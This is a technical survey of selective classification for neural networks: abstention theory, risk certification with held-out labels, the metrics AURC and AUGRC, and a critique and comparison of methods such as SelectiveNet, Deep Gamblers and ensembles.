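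Users are likely to choose confidence thresholds between those for a rejection cost near 1/2 and a ban on errors. Jiang worked out how much abstaining helps at these thresholds, again for noise-free labels. As before, the rejection cost is c = 1 − t for a confidence threshold t, and abstaining doesn't help up to t = 1/2. The gain from abstaining is the lowest worst-case cost of a learner that must always answer, divided by that of a learner that may abstain. Above t = 1/2, the gain is at most 1/(2c), and how close a learner can get to this bound depends on the class.

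| Class of functions | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|
| Separate facts, where one label reveals nothing about another | exactly 1/(2c) |
| Thresholds on a line | of order 1/c |
| Rules that copy one of many yes-or-no features | of order log(1/c), given enough data |
| Intervals, boxes, and linear classifiers in two or more dimensions | at most a constant, given enough data |

When the facts are separate, the learner has no information about one it hasn't seen, so guessing has an expected loss of 1/2 and abstaining has a loss of c. The gain is therefore 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9.

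The result for thresholds is similar. A learner that rejects only in the gap around θ has a loss of at most 2c/(n + 1) on average, while one that must guess in the gap has a loss of order 1/n in the worst case, regardless of c.

Intervals behave differently because of the tiny exceptions that made coverage collapse. In the hardest case for the learner, almost every input is negative and an unseen input is an exception with probability c. Answering "negative" then has an expected cost of c, the same as abstaining. Allowing some errors also removes the collapse, since the worst-case cost for intervals falls in proportion to 1/n at any fixed t below 1, but stays above a positive constant for every n if errors are forbidden.

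The limit at t = 1 depends on a class's "star number". This is the largest number of inputs that can be given a default labelling such that, for each input, some classifier in the class differs from the default on that input alone. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. Jiang shows that between t = 1/2 and t = 1, two classes with the same star number and VC dimension can still have costs that differ by a factor of order 1/c, if the VC dimension is at least that large.

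These results describe the worst distribution for each class. Real data may be easier, so a gain of order one for linear classifiers doesn't mean that abstaining is useless on a particular dataset.

### Certifying a trained network

These bounds grow with the size of the class, so they are usually far too loose for a neural network with millions of parameters. But once the network and its confidence score are fixed, only the threshold has to be chosen, so a modest number of new labelled examples is enough for a useful guarantee.

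Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call their procedure "selection with guaranteed risk". The user chooses a target for the selective risk and a failure probability δ, and supplies m labelled examples that played no part in training. The algorithm ranks them by confidence and finds a threshold by binary search. At each step it counts the answered examples, a, and the errors among them, k, and solves

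Σ_{j=0}^{k} (a choose j)·b^j·(1 − b)^(a−j) = δ′, where δ′ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.

The solution *b*, known as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, is the error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *a* answers is δ′. If *b* is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold and answers more examples. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Dividing δ by the number of steps accounts for the chance that the bound is wrong at any one of them.

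In an invented example, m = 1,000, the target is 5% and δ = 0.05. There are ten steps, so δ′ = 0.005.

| Step | Answered | Errors | Observed error | Bound b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.8% | answer more |
| 2 | 750 | 10 | 1.3% | 2.8% | answer more |
| 3 | 875 | 35 | 4.0% | 6.0% | answer fewer |
| 4 | 812 | 20 | 2.5% | 4.2% | answer more |
| 5 | 843 | 27 | 3.2% | 5.1% | answer fewer |

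The other five steps narrow the number of answers to between 812 and 843, a coverage of 81% to 84%. At the third step the observed error was below the target, but the algorithm still moved on to another threshold because a true error rate as high as 6% could not be excluded at the chosen confidence. The algorithm as printed returns the last threshold it tries, whose error bound may be slightly above the target, so a user should instead keep the last threshold whose bound met the target.

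Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers with δ = 0.001, using half of each held-out set to choose the threshold and half to check it. They ranked images by their maximum softmax probability (MSP). On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test half and erred on 0.92% of those images. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a common test counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable. On that test, with a target of 2%, a ResNet-50 answered 59% of images with an error rate of 1.89%. The test error was below the target in every row of their tables.

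However, the printed bounds seem too low. In the CIFAR-10 case, the algorithm classified about 3,900 of 5,000 images and made 31 errors, for which the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the printed 0.99%. For the ImageNet case, it gives about 2.3% instead of 2%. The measured errors are unaffected, but a valid certificate for those targets would have required lower coverage.

The proof also has a gap, because the thresholds tried in the search depend on labels already used, but the proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed. A safer approach is to list all candidate thresholds before looking at any labels and divide δ by the number of candidates. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, generalizes this approach by treating the choice among candidate rules as a set of simultaneous hypothesis tests.

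### Coverage with 250, 500 and 1,000 labels

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used a fixed list to measure how much coverage a small labelled set can certify. The network was a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The list had 315 rules, made up of five confidence scores with 21 thresholds each, at three sizes of the labelled set. With an overall δ of 0.05, each rule gets δ′ = 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. These are the results for MSP with a target of 5%, checked on 10,000 test images:

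| Labelled images | Answered | Errors | Certified bound | Test coverage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.4% | 1.28% |
| 1,000 | 845 | 15 | 4.04% | 84.8% | 2.06% |

The user sets the 5% target. A rule qualifies if its certified bound, computed from the labelled images, is no higher than that target. The test error is measured on one further sample and can't certify the rule after the fact. Here it is much lower than the bound because all 315 bounds have to hold at once with 95% confidence.

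With fewer labels, the classifier answered fewer images but did not make more errors. At 250 labels it rejected 29% of test images, even though its error rate on the rest was far below 5%. With no errors, the bound is 1 − δ′^(1/a), so certifying 5% takes at least 171 correct answers. A single error raises the requirement to about 220. A user who had fixed one threshold in advance would need only 59 correct answers, so most of the requirement at this sample size comes from comparing so many rules.

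A weaker ranking is especially harmful when labels are scarce, because an error among the most confident answers can rule out every useful threshold. One of Gogulapati's scores measured how far an image's features lie from the average for its predicted class. With 250 or 500 labels, no threshold on this score could be certified to meet the 5% error target. With 1,000 labels, coverage reached 62%. A 10% target is less informative, because the network errs on only 7.1% of test images when it answers all of them.

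The study used one network from one training run, so small differences between scores mean little. Its certificates bound the average error among answered images, and an individual answer can be much less reliable than that average. The certificates also hold only for new images from the same source as the labelled ones. Despite the name ShiftGuard, Gogulapati ran no tests on shifted data.

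## How is the quality of abstention measured?

A certificate describes a classifier at one threshold. Researchers who compare confidence scores usually don't know which threshold a user will choose, so they evaluate every threshold. They sort the test predictions from most to least confident, lower the threshold one prediction at a time and plot the selective risk at each coverage, which gives the risk–coverage curve.

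### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose classifier A makes ten predictions, three of them wrong:

| Rank | Score | Outcome | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | wrong | 20% | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
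| 7 | 0.76 | right | 70% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.68 | right | 80% | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.59 | wrong | 90% | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 0.300 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, 0.224. Lower is better. If several predictions have the same score, their order is arbitrary, so Gogulapati averages the risk over all possible orders.

Even a perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because the classifier must answer the three examples it gets wrong as coverage rises to 100%. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore subtract the AURC of the ordering that is "optimal in hindsight", which puts all errors last. In this example, that AURC is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 = 0.065, so the excess, or E-AURC, is 0.159. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a, the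 subtracted AURC is about 1 − a + a·ln a.

The AUROC for errors is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The error at rank 2 outranks six right answers and the other two errors outrank none, so 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714. A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, and a random ordering has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

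Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a fourth measure. They divide the errors so far by the number of all inputs, not only the answered ones, and call the result the generalized risk. At 20% coverage it is 0.1 for classifier A, while the selective risk is 0.5. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUGRC) of 0.105. It also follows from the accuracy and the AUROC:

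AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

which is 0.06 + 0.045 for classifier A. If one draws two predictions at random, the AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and has a higher score than the second.

### When the measures disagree

Classifier B also gets three of ten predictions wrong, but its errors are at ranks 5, 7 and 8.

| Measure | Better if | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | lower | 0.224 | 0.166 |
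| E-AURC | lower | 0.159 | 0.101 |
| AUROC for errors | higher | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.105 | 0.115 |

B scores better on the first two measures and A on the last two. At 40% coverage, B makes no errors and A errs on 25% of its answers. At 80% coverage, A errs on 12.5% of its answers and B on 37.5%. The AURC weights the selective risk equally at all coverages. The AUGRC uses the generalized risk, which equals the selective risk times the coverage, so it gives more weight to high coverages, where A is better.

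The AURC and the AUGRC also weight individual errors differently. Suppose an error at rank i + 1 swaps places with a correct prediction at rank i. With n predictions, the AURC rises by 1/(i·n), which is largest at the top of the list, while the AUGRC always rises by 1/n². Among 10,000 predictions, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC.

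As a result, a classifier can have a better AURC than another despite being worse in both accuracy and ranking. A third classifier, with errors at ranks 5, 6, 7 and 9, has lower accuracy than A and a slightly lower AUROC (0.708), but a better AURC (0.218). Traub and colleagues built a similar example with twenty predictions and argue that a measure for comparing methods should never allow this. It can't happen with the AUGRC, which falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. The third classifier's AUGRC is 0.150, the worst of the three.

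This is a good argument for general benchmarks, but the AURC's weight on confident errors is not always a fault. A user who plans to answer only the easiest 40% of inputs should choose B, which has the better AURC. If the coverage is known, classifiers can be compared directly by their selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when only a range of coverages matters.

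The E-AURC still depends on accuracy, although subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering was meant to remove that dependence. If the scores are random, the selective risk of a classifier with accuracy a is about 1 − a at every coverage, so its E-AURC is about −a·ln a. This is 0.25 for a classifier with 30% errors and 0.049 for one with 5% errors, although their scores are equally useless. The AUROC is 0.5 for both, but it measures only ranking, so it cannot be used to tell which system makes fewer undetected errors.

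### Recomputing the rankings

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, and averaged the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Significance tests on the resamples showed that both rankings were fairly stable, so the differences came mainly from the choice of measure rather than chance variation in the test data.

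On CIFAR-10, the AURC and AUGRC disagreed on whether the score from Deep Gamblers was better than one from Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over random deletions of parts of the network. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but by AURC it was eighth and dropout was fifth. By AUGRC, Deep Gamblers was third and dropout was seventh. The difference came from a few very confident errors. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors were among roughly the most confident 27% of predictions, but they raised its AURC considerably. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the AURC may penalise a score for faults in the test set.

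However, a change in rank can reflect a very small change in performance. On the BREEDS dataset, the same dropout score fell from fourth place to ninth, but its AUGRC was 0.00698, against 0.00686 for the scores in fourth place. The study shows that published rankings depend on the measure, but not that users who relied on the AURC usually chose a much worse score.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is different from how well the scores order the predictions. Classifier A's scores average 0.81, but its accuracy is only 0.70. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.68, much closer to the accuracy, without changing the order. The classifier therefore answers the same inputs at any given coverage, and all four measures keep their values. Conversely, a score of 0.7 for all ten predictions would match the overall accuracy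 exactly but would not show which answers to trust.

Calibration does matter if the user sets the threshold from the cost of abstaining, c. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule requires a probability of at least 0.8, so classifier A answers six inputs with the original scores and four with the squared ones. A user who picks the threshold from held-out labels, to reach a target coverage or selective risk, does not need calibrated scores.

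The rescaling has to be strictly monotone, so a higher score always stays higher. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists histogram binning among the methods that leave the accepted set unchanged. But binning gives all scores in an interval the same value, so the choice among the tied inputs becomes effectively random, as the paper later notes.

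Temperature scaling, the most common method for calibrating networks, divides all of a network's raw class scores (its logits) by a number T before the softmax. With two classes, MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the order can't change. With three or more classes it can, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot illustrates:

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 3 |
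|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At low temperatures, MSP depends mostly on the nearest rival class, which is much nearer for the second input. At high temperatures, it depends on the total distance to all rivals, which is 2 for the first input and 3.1 for the second. The classifier would therefore answer the first input before the second at T = 1 and after it at T = 3.

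Such a swap needs only one temperature between 1 and the chosen T at which the two inputs' scores are equal, and the example survives small changes to the logits. Rabanser and Papernot are therefore wrong to infer that swaps affect a vanishingly small share of inputs from the fact that two inputs' scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. How often swaps occur has to be measured, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which temperature scaling slightly improved ranking.

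### Splitting the gap to a perfect ordering

The E-AURC summarizes in a single number how far a classifier's ordering is from perfect. Rabanser and Papernot study this distance at each coverage q. If a classifier has accuracy a when it answers everything, a perfect ordering has a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage a and a/q beyond it. The gap is this perfect selective accuracy minus the actual one. For classifier A it is 0.5 at 20% coverage, 0.2 at 50% and zero at 80%, because by then the classifier has answered all seven inputs it gets right. The average gap over all coverages is the E-AURC.

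The gap is at most the sum of five terms. The table covers the case of two classes, where p(x) is the probability that the classifier's answer on x is right.

| Term | Definition | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | average of 1 − max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over answered inputs | none, but repeated labels can measure it |
| Model limits | average of \|p(x) − η(x)\| over answered inputs | a larger or better trained model |
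| Ranking error | average p(x) over the share q of inputs with the highest p(x), minus average p(x) over answered inputs | a score that reorders inputs |
| Sampling noise | a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n), for n test examples | more test data |
| Residual slack | imperfect optimisation, distribution shift, tied scores and similar | depends on the cause |

The bound is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In practice, distribution shift is the most important part of the residual slack, and the gap widened as the shift became more severe in the paper's experiments.

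### Does the proof hold?

The bound is false as stated. Suppose η(x) = 0.3 for every input and the classifier always answers "positive". It is right 30% of the time, so p(x) = η(x) and the model-limits term is zero. The ranking error is also zero, because all inputs are equally hard, and label noise contributes 0.3. These three terms sum to 0.3, but at 20% coverage the benchmark is 1 and the selective accuracy is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7.

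The model-limits term mistakenly compares p(x) with the probability of the positive class instead of the probability of the more likely class. Replacing |p(x) − η(x)| with max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) − p(x) gives 0.4 in the example, and the sum is then 0.7, as required. The error does not show up in the published proof because the proof's middle term is the average difference between p(x) and an indicator of whether the answer is right, which is always zero, since p(x) is by definition the probability that the answer is right.

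The corrected bound is true, but its terms don't show where the gap comes from. Label noise and the corrected model-limits term add up to exactly the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed because the benchmark is at most 1. The bound therefore holds even without the ranking term. At full coverage the gap is always zero, yet label noise and the model-limits term still add up to the classifier's whole error rate.

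The gap to the benchmark splits exactly into only two parts, the ranking error and the difference between the benchmark and the average p(x) under the best possible ordering, where p(x) is the probability that the model's prediction on x is correct. If the labels contain no noise, p(x) is 0 or 1 for every input, so the best ordering reaches the benchmark and the whole gap is ranking error. A weak model makes more mistakes, but the benchmark already reflects them because it starts from the model's own accuracy. The model's limits then widen the gap only if they also make its mistakes harder to find.

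The sampling term also needs a correction, because at coverage q the classifier answers only about q·n of the n test examples. This makes the estimate of selective accuracy much noisier at low coverage. With 10,000 test examples and 1% coverage, the estimate rests on about 100 answers.

### Why noisy labels put the benchmark out of reach

In his thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) notes that a score reaches the benchmark if it perfectly separates correct predictions from wrong ones. With noisy labels, no score can do this reliably, because identical inputs get the same score even if their labels differ. The perfect ordering is based on which predictions turn out to be correct, and nobody knows this when the classifier must decide whether to abstain.

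The five inputs used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule show the size of the effect. The best classifier's average accuracy on them is 79.4%, so the benchmark is perfect accuracy at 60% coverage. The optimal rule, which uses the true posteriors, reaches 90.7% at that coverage, and neither more data nor a better score can close the remaining gap of 9.3 points. The extended proof by Rabanser and Papernot obscures this because it takes the share of inputs with p(x) = 1 to be at least *a*. That share is actually at most *a*, and it is zero in this example.

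It is difficult to measure how much of a real gap is due to noise. Rabanser and Papernot tested a small version of Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. However, they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, which probably also separates easy questions from those that are difficult but not noisy. A model with low accuracy can have a large E-AURC without any label noise, since random confidence scores alone can give an E-AURC of up to 0.368, depending on the accuracy.

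### Four scores on CIFAR-100

The two researchers also compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score on CIFAR-100. The baseline was MSP, and the second method was MSP after temperature scaling. The third was self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful training labels as it goes along, and the fourth was an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Rabanser gives these results, with the E-AURC first and the ECE in brackets:

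| Method | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error and left its E-AURC practically unchanged. Self-adaptive training lowered this network's E-AURC somewhat, but its calibration error stayed high. This is good evidence that calibration error and E-AURC can change separately. Ensembles had the lowest E-AURC throughout, 16% to 24% below that of MSP.

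Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensembles' gain to better ranking. Part of the gain may come from higher accuracy, since ensembles usually make fewer errors and the E-AURC tends to fall as an already fairly accurate classifier improves. We can't separate the two effects using the table because it doesn't include accuracies.

Their results for Gemma 3 do allow such a check. On MMLU, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 59.6% and an E-AURC of 0.107, and the 12-billion-parameter model had 74.5% and 0.082. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. But random scores would give an E-AURC of about 0.308 at the first accuracy and 0.219 at the second, so the smaller model's E-AURC is 35% of the random value and the larger model's is 37%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both are at 35%. The larger model made fewer errors, but by this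 measure its scores were no better at telling errors from correct answers.

Because p(x) is unknown, Rabanser and Papernot also looked for ranking error indirectly. They trained a small network on the internal features of a ResNet-18 to predict whether the classifier would err, and compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew during training for MSP and temperature scaling and stayed near zero for the other two methods. They interpret this as a sign that the features contain information about errors that MSP doesn't use. But squared error also depends on calibration, so the small network could achieve a lower error by rescaling the confidence without changing the ranking of inputs. Comparing the AUROC of the two scores would rule this out.

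## How do neural networks decide when to abstain, and does training for it help?

Most neural networks learn only to classify, and users add a reject option afterwards by choosing a confidence score and a threshold. Other networks also learn during training when to abstain. All the comparisons in this section use test data that resemble the training data.

### Scores from a finished network

A network for K classes turns an input into features, combines them into one logit per class, v₁ to v_K, and applies the softmax to get probabilities s₁ to s_K. The usual confidence scores come from the logits, the probabilities or several runs of the network.

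| Score | Calculation | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest s_k | none |
| Negative entropy | Σ s_k·log s_k | none |
| Logit margin | largest logit minus the second largest | none |
| Normalised logit | largest logit divided by (Σ\|v_k\|^p)^(1/p) | choosing p |
| Monte Carlo dropout | average prediction over random deletions of parts of the network, then entropy or MSP | many runs per input |
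| Ensemble | average prediction of several networks, then MSP | several training runs |
| Training dynamics | agreement between the final label and those of snapshots saved during training | storing and running the snapshots |

If the softmax outputs equal the true posteriors, MSP is the right score, because Chow's rule compares the largest posterior with 1 − c. Entropy gives the same order for two classes but not for more. For example, input P might have posterior (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) and input Q (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). The most probable class is wrong 45% of the time on P and 40% of the time on Q, so a classifier should answer Q before P. Entropy reverses this order, with 0.69 for P and 1.23 for Q, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

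MSP can rank inputs differently when a temperature rescales the logits, as the previous section showed. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* treats this as a defect and proposes scores based on margins between raw logits. Dividing all logits by the same number shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. That ranking can still be wrong, because the margin between the top two logits ignores the remaining classes. An input with posterior probabilities of 0.5 for one class and 0.05 for each of ten others has a larger margin than an input with 0.7 and 0.3, but its chance of error is 50% instead of 30%.

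Monte Carlo dropout has not justified its extra computation. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) averaged 30 runs per image, and the resulting scores were consistently worse at ranking errors than MSP from a single run. The paper used entropy to score the averaged predictions, so some of the difference may come from the entropy rather than the sampling.

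Ensembles have a better record. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, compared eight algorithms on images from ImageNet. The two best were ensembles and a single network trained to make several predictions at once. The order in which an ensemble's outputs are combined matters. Rabanser averages the networks' probabilities and then takes the maximum, whereas the formula printed in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) averages each network's own maximum. If one network outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), the first calculation gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.9, so only the first reflects the networks' disagreement.

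Training several networks takes a lot of compute. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a kind of ensemble that needs less, because it follows how a single network's predictions change during training. An input whose predicted label was still changing late in training gets a low score.

### Three losses for learning to abstain

SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head outputs class probabilities s(x), and the selection head outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1, where a high value means "answer". An auxiliary head u(x) also predicts the class, but only during training. For a target coverage q, the loss is

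β·{average of g(x)·ℓ(s(x), y) / φ + λ·max(0, q − φ)²} + (1 − β)·average of ℓ(u(x), y).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, and φ is the average of g(x), used as the measure of coverage. The constants β and λ weight the terms. Suppose four inputs have cross-entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and the selection head gives them scores of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Coverage is then 0.75, and the weighted average loss is 0.37, compared with an unweighted average of 0.70. If the target coverage is 0.8, the loss also includes a penalty of λ·0.05². The auxiliary head classifies every input, which keeps the shared layers from overfitting to the inputs that the selection head scores highly.

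*Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out that SelectiveNet never makes a firm selection during training. The hardest input in the example keeps a fifth of its weight, although the finished classifier will either answer it or reject it. To fix this, the paper adds random noise to the selection scores and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1, while keeping the gradients usable for training.

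Deep Gamblers (Liu and colleagues, 2019) adds an output for abstention and treats classification as a bet. A gambler with one unit of money stakes s_k on each class k and keeps s_{K+1}. A stake on the true class y pays back o times its value and the other stakes are lost, so the gambler ends with o·s_y + s_{K+1}. The loss is the negative logarithm of this amount, up to a constant:

L = −log(s_y + s_{K+1}/o).

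A higher payoff o encourages betting over keeping the money. After training, the classifier rejects the inputs with the largest s_{K+1}. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still presents SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as the main examples of building abstention into training.

The payoff in Deep Gamblers is the same for every example. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) instead lets each example's target change as the network learns. For the first epochs (passes through the training data), the target t_y for the labelled class is 1. After that, each epoch replaces it with γ·t_y + (1 − γ)·s_y, a running average of the network's own predictions. In its simplest form the loss is

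L = −t_y·log s_y − (1 − t_y)·log s_{K+1}.

(The version that Pugnana and colleagues print also keeps the target's weights on the other classes.) Suppose γ = 0.9 and the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.1, perhaps because the label is wrong. The target for that class falls to 0.91 after one update and 0.21 after twenty, so most of the weight moves from the label to abstention. The initial delay lets the network learn the ordinary task first.

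### How the losses relate to Chow's rule

The table compares these three losses with the consistent surrogates by showing how they would rank inputs P and Q from above, again assuming that training can choose among all functions.

| Quantity | P | Q | Answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of error | 0.45 | 0.40 | Q |
| MSP from true posteriors | 0.55 | 0.60 | Q |
| SelectiveNet: expected cross-entropy | 0.69 | 1.23 | P |
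| Deep Gamblers, o = 1.9: money kept | 0.95 | 0.84 | Q |
| Deep Gamblers, o = 3: money kept | 0 | 0.60 | P |
| Self-adaptive training, targets equal to posteriors: abstention output | 0.495 | 0.60 | P |

SelectiveNet requires a minimum coverage, and Franc and colleagues' result implies that the best classifier under this constraint answers the inputs with the lowest expected loss. For cross-entropy, the expected loss is the entropy of the posterior, so an ideal selection head ranks inputs by entropy. This ranking agrees with Chow's rule for two classes but can violate it for more.

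Deep Gamblers is more closely linked to Chow's rule. If the payoff is o and class k has probability η_k, each unit bet on class k returns o·η_k on average, so the best bettor keeps all the money exactly when no class has a probability above 1/o. This is Chow's condition for abstaining at a rejection cost c when o = 1/(1 − c), so a cost of 0.2 corresponds to a payoff of 1.25. For payoffs up to 2, the bettor bets only on the most probable class and keeps steadily less as that class's probability rises above 1/o, so the amount kept ranks the inputs above the threshold correctly.

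When the payoff o is above 2, the bettor can profit by betting on several classes. At o = 3, staking 0.55 and 0.45 on the two possible classes of P returns at least 1.35 whichever class is correct. The bettor keeps nothing in reserve, so the classifier treats P as its safest input even though its answer is almost a coin flip.

Self-adaptive training resembles the (K+1)-output cross-entropy that Mao and colleagues analysed, but its weights depend on the network's own predictions instead of being fixed at 1 and 1 − c. Their consistency proof doesn't cover such weights, and self-adaptive training has no consistency proof of its own. If the targets settled at the true posteriors η_k, the best output would be η_k² for each class and 1 − Ση_k² for abstention. Ranking inputs by the abstention output would then mean accepting P before Q, but ranking them by the largest class output (0.30 for P and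 0.36 for Q) would mean accepting Q first.

These conflicts arise only when inputs are ambiguous in different ways, which may be rare in datasets with clean labels. But they show that a learned selector can be worse than the class probabilities of the same network, even with unlimited data.

### Replacing the selector with softmax scores

The early results favoured the trained methods. *Self-Adaptive Training* gives these error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

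| Coverage | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05 | 6.12 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| 95% | 3.37 | 3.49 | 4.16 | 4.55 | 4.58 |
| 90% | 1.93 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 2.92 |

The figures for the rival methods come from the papers that introduced them, so the networks differ in more than how they abstain. Self-adaptive training already has the lowest error rate at full coverage, where no classifier abstains. It also ranks errors better, as rejecting 10% of images removed 71% of its errors, compared with 68% for Deep Gamblers and 62% for MSP. This could be because the selector is good or because training gave the network better class probabilities.

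Feng and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations by taking networks trained with earlier methods, ignoring the selection head or abstention output, and ranking inputs by the largest class probability instead. This lowered error rates at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. The trained networks' advantage over ordinary ones therefore came from better classifiers, and the selectors designed for abstention made the results worse. They also added a term to the training loss that penalises high entropy and so favours definite predictions, which improved the results further.

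A later comparison suggests that this finding may not be universal. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) trains a network's features so that images of the same class lie close together. It compares this method with others on CelebA (photographs of faces) and CIFAR-100. In one tally, the new method had significantly lower selective risk than self-adaptive training at 12 of 14 coverages when self-adaptive training used its own abstention output, and at all 14 when it used MSP. For Deep Gamblers, the counts were 11 and 13. Switching to MSP therefore did not seem to help these two methods, although counts against a third method are only indirect evidence. The new method also had significantly lower selective risk than an ordinary network with MSP at all 14 coverages, so training can still help even if a special selector doesn't.

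### A benchmark of 18 methods

Most of these experiments used a few image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data such as financial or medical records. They gave every method the same kind of network, tuned each with 20 trials, and set its threshold on held-out data for seven coverages from 70% to 99%.

Because some datasets are much harder than others, they divided each error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. A value of 1 means that the network, on the inputs it classifies, is no better than this baseline. The table includes REG, a method by Franc and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors.

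| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% | More classes, 99% | More classes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network with MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble and the single network with MSP had the lowest average errors of the 18 methods. The ensemble also had the best average rank at every coverage, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied with the best. Deep Gamblers was one of the two worst methods on two-class data, with relative errors of 0.615 at 99% coverage and 0.564 at 70%. Much of its disadvantage was already present at 99% coverage, when it answered nearly every input, so its classifier was weaker as well as its ranking of inputs by confidence.

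The same comparison suggests that the ensemble does better because it makes fewer errors overall, not because it benefits more from abstaining. With more than two classes, the ensemble made fewer errors than the single network at both 99% and 70% coverage, but reducing coverage from 99% to 70% lowered the relative error of both by about 36%. This is only a rough test, because the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the most common class also changes with coverage.

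REG's poor result is surprising because, in theory, its score f(x) is ideal for ranking. REG fits f(x) by minimising its squared difference from the predictor's actual loss, so with unlimited data f(x) equals the chance of error. But REG trains the classifier on half of the data and the score on the other half, so the classifier is less accurate and there are few errors to train the score on.

ConfidNet, another method in the benchmark, adds a small network that learns to predict the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. This probability is usually low when the classifier errs, and unlike MSP it can't be high for a confident mistake. But it depends on the true label, which is unknown at test time, so the added network can only learn the probability's average for each input. If the classifier's posteriors are perfect, this average is Ση_k², which again ranks P (0.505) above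 Q (0.40).

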